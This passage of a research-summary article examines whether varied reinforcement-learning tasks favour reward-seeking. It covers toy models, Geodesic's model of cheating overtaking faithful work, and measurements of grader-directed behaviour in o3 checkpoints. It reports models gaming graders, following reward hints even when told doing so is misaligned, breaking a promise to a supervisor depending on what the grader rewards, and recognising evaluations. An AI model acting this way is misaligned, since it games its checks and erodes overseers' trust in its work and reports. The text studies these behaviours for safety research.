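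In a simplified version, each feature has a value that starts at zero, and training raises the values of the goal's two features equally until they add up to 4. Training on a red cross brings red and cross to 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red and ring already add up to 2, so red rises to 3 and ring only to 1. The agent would then prefer a black cross to a black ring, although it trained on rings last. Reversing the order would leave ring at 2 and cross at 1, which would flip the preference. If the second goal were a black ring instead of a red one, ring would reach 2.

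The real method predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. But only a handful of shapes and colours were relevant to these agents, and nobody has a comparable list of what is relevant to a language model.

### Why more environments might favour reward-seeking

Moving the coin works because it makes the unwanted goal fail. But some unwanted goals succeed in every environment a developer might add. For example, a model could learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. If the model guesses correctly, this works as well in a coding task as in a game.

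*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that training on varied tasks could even encourage reward-seeking. The agent can approach each task with a local skill or by reasoning about the reward, and each approach improves with practice. A local skill may be useful in only one environment. If reasoning about reward transfers between environments, practicing it in one also improves it in the others.

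To see the effect, take an agent that makes 100 attempts in each environment. Every attempt with the local skill improves it by 3 units in that environment and nowhere else. Every attempt at reward-seeking improves that skill by 1 unit there and by 0.1 units in each other environment. If the agent initially uses each approach half the time, the local skill gains 150 units in every environment. With N environments, reward-seeking gains

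50 × (1 + 0.1 × (N − 1))

With one environment, that is only 50 units. With 21 it is 150, the same as the local skill, and with 101 it is 550. If the agent rarely tries reward-seeking at first, catching up with the local skill takes more environments.

| Share of attempts that use reward-seeking at first | Environments needed to match the local skill's gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21 |
| 10% | 261 |
| 1% | 2,961 |

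Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more environments gives the same thresholds, because it reduces practice at both approaches equally.

This calculation covers only the initial speed of learning. In the full model, the agent also shifts towards whichever approach earns more reward, and the habit of reasoning about reward can itself transfer. *Physics of RL* looks most closely at a case where reward-seeking starts out more successful than the local skill. There too, the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments are needed for it to take over. On a log-log plot of these two quantities, the boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

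The argument depends on whether useful skills are local. If the local skill in the example also passed on a tenth of each gain to every other environment, it would stay three times as fast as reward-seeking with equal practice, however many environments there were. One reader of the post objected that arithmetic isn't reward-seeking but probably generalises well too. The same may be true of debugging or planning. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't strengthen the reward-seeking approach.

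Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), published in December, introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change the pressure behind an unwanted trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and measuring these pressures would give researchers a shared way to test them. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework against several training pipelines and models, so it is better supported than the toy model.

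### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that wants to help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact coding style, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. The measure is

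grader gap = (share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so drawing attention to a style should not by itself produce a gap.

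Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a run that trained for capability, without safety training. The gap tended to grow over the run. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed small, so the later versions had not just become more obedient in general. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the increase on some coding and alignment tasks.

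The alignment tasks included a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish its work. Whether the late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether the documents said the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task, but this made much less difference to the early version. The researchers also checked their measure on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

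*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives more direct evidence about the concept involved. Its prompts pair a simple instruction with stray text indicating that a different answer earns a reward. Late versions of o3 followed this hint more often than early ones, sometimes even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned. They also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" but not "cost" or "loss", so their behaviour depended on what the label meant and not just on the presence of a conspicuous clue.

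The released o3, which had gone through safety training, followed the hints less often than the late version. Researchers disagree about how much that training removed the tendency and how much it taught the model to recognise tests.

None of this tests the toy model's prediction about variety, because the researchers compared versions of o3 that had trained for different lengths of time and did not vary the number of environments. Longer training can have an effect even without new tasks. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two open models that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. The model with more training mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be under evaluation.

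Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the two-copy method to Olmo 3 before and after this training and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison why their results differ.

An overseer might detect a model's thoughts about the grader before they show in its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. It is best not to use such monitors in the reward, because rewarding a model for satisfying a detector can make the detector less reliable, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

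### What the starting model contributes

In the example with environments, reward-seeking needed about eleven times as many of them when its initial share fell from 10% to 1%. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, thinks this starting point deserves much more attention. It uses a simple model in which each strategy has a score that determines how often the agent uses it. Each update changes the score in proportion to

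p × (r − average reward)

where p is how often the agent currently uses the strategy and r is the reward it earns.

A model might complete tasks to help the user in 30% of its attempts, complete them to get a reward in 10%, and fail in the other 60%. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.4, so each success earns 0.6 more than average. The update is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for helping and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for seeking reward. The more common motive gains three times as much, although both earn the same reward. Geodesic proves that, with smooth updates, this motive's lead keeps growing. In real training, the model learns from a limited sample of attempts, so luck in the first few steps can also decide which motive gets ahead.

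A head start is less secure when the unwanted strategy gets more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully but can always get full reward by cheating. If it begins with 30% faithful attempts, 2% cheating and 68% failures, the average reward is 0.26. The update is 0.3 × 0.54, or about 0.16, for faithful work and 0.02 × 0.74, or about 0.015, for cheating, so faithful work pulls ahead at first. But once the model works faithfully 95% of the time and cheats 5% of the time, the average reward is 0.81. Faithful work gets 0.8, slightly less than average, so its update is now negative while the update for cheating is positive, and with enough training cheating overtakes faithful work.

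Geodesic's model has a single task, so it can't show the effects of task variety, and it is meant to build intuition rather than describe real language models. It has some experimental support. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning can direct different problems to different strategies already in the pretraining data. On this view, adding documents about good conduct before reinforcement learning, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, could help by making the intended motives more common at the start.

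### Which concepts variety can remove

Variety removes an unwanted concept when acting on that concept earns less reward in the new tasks and the agent can learn the intended concept instead. Whether the tasks meet these conditions matters more than how many there are. CoinRun's levels already varied widely in obstacles and layout, but its agents still learned to run right because the coin was in the same place in every level. Moving the coin in a few levels did more to correct this than thousands of new layouts could.

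Reward-seeking is much harder to remove this way, because doing what the grader rewards earns reward in every environment. A developer could add misleading hints about the grader, but the model might just get better at guessing what the grader rewards. If reasoning about reward also transfers better than the skills the developer wants, each new environment further favors reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that fit training this well, so if it were eliminated, another might develop in its place.

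Improving the graders may help more than adding tasks. In Geodesic's example, faithful work had only a temporary head start because cheating earned a reward of 1 and faithful work earned 0.8. If cheating earned no more than faithful work, the head start would last, and the developer would have good reason to invest in the starting model.

A concept that transfers across tasks can also be a good one. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI study in which reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, broadly improved results on alignment tests. They succeeded with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also improved in subject areas left out of training. The effect was much weaker in other models, possibly because the training data wasn't good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve. The scores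 don't establish that GPT-OSS-20B learned to value truthfulness, because a model that learned to look truthful to its grader could also do better on these tests.
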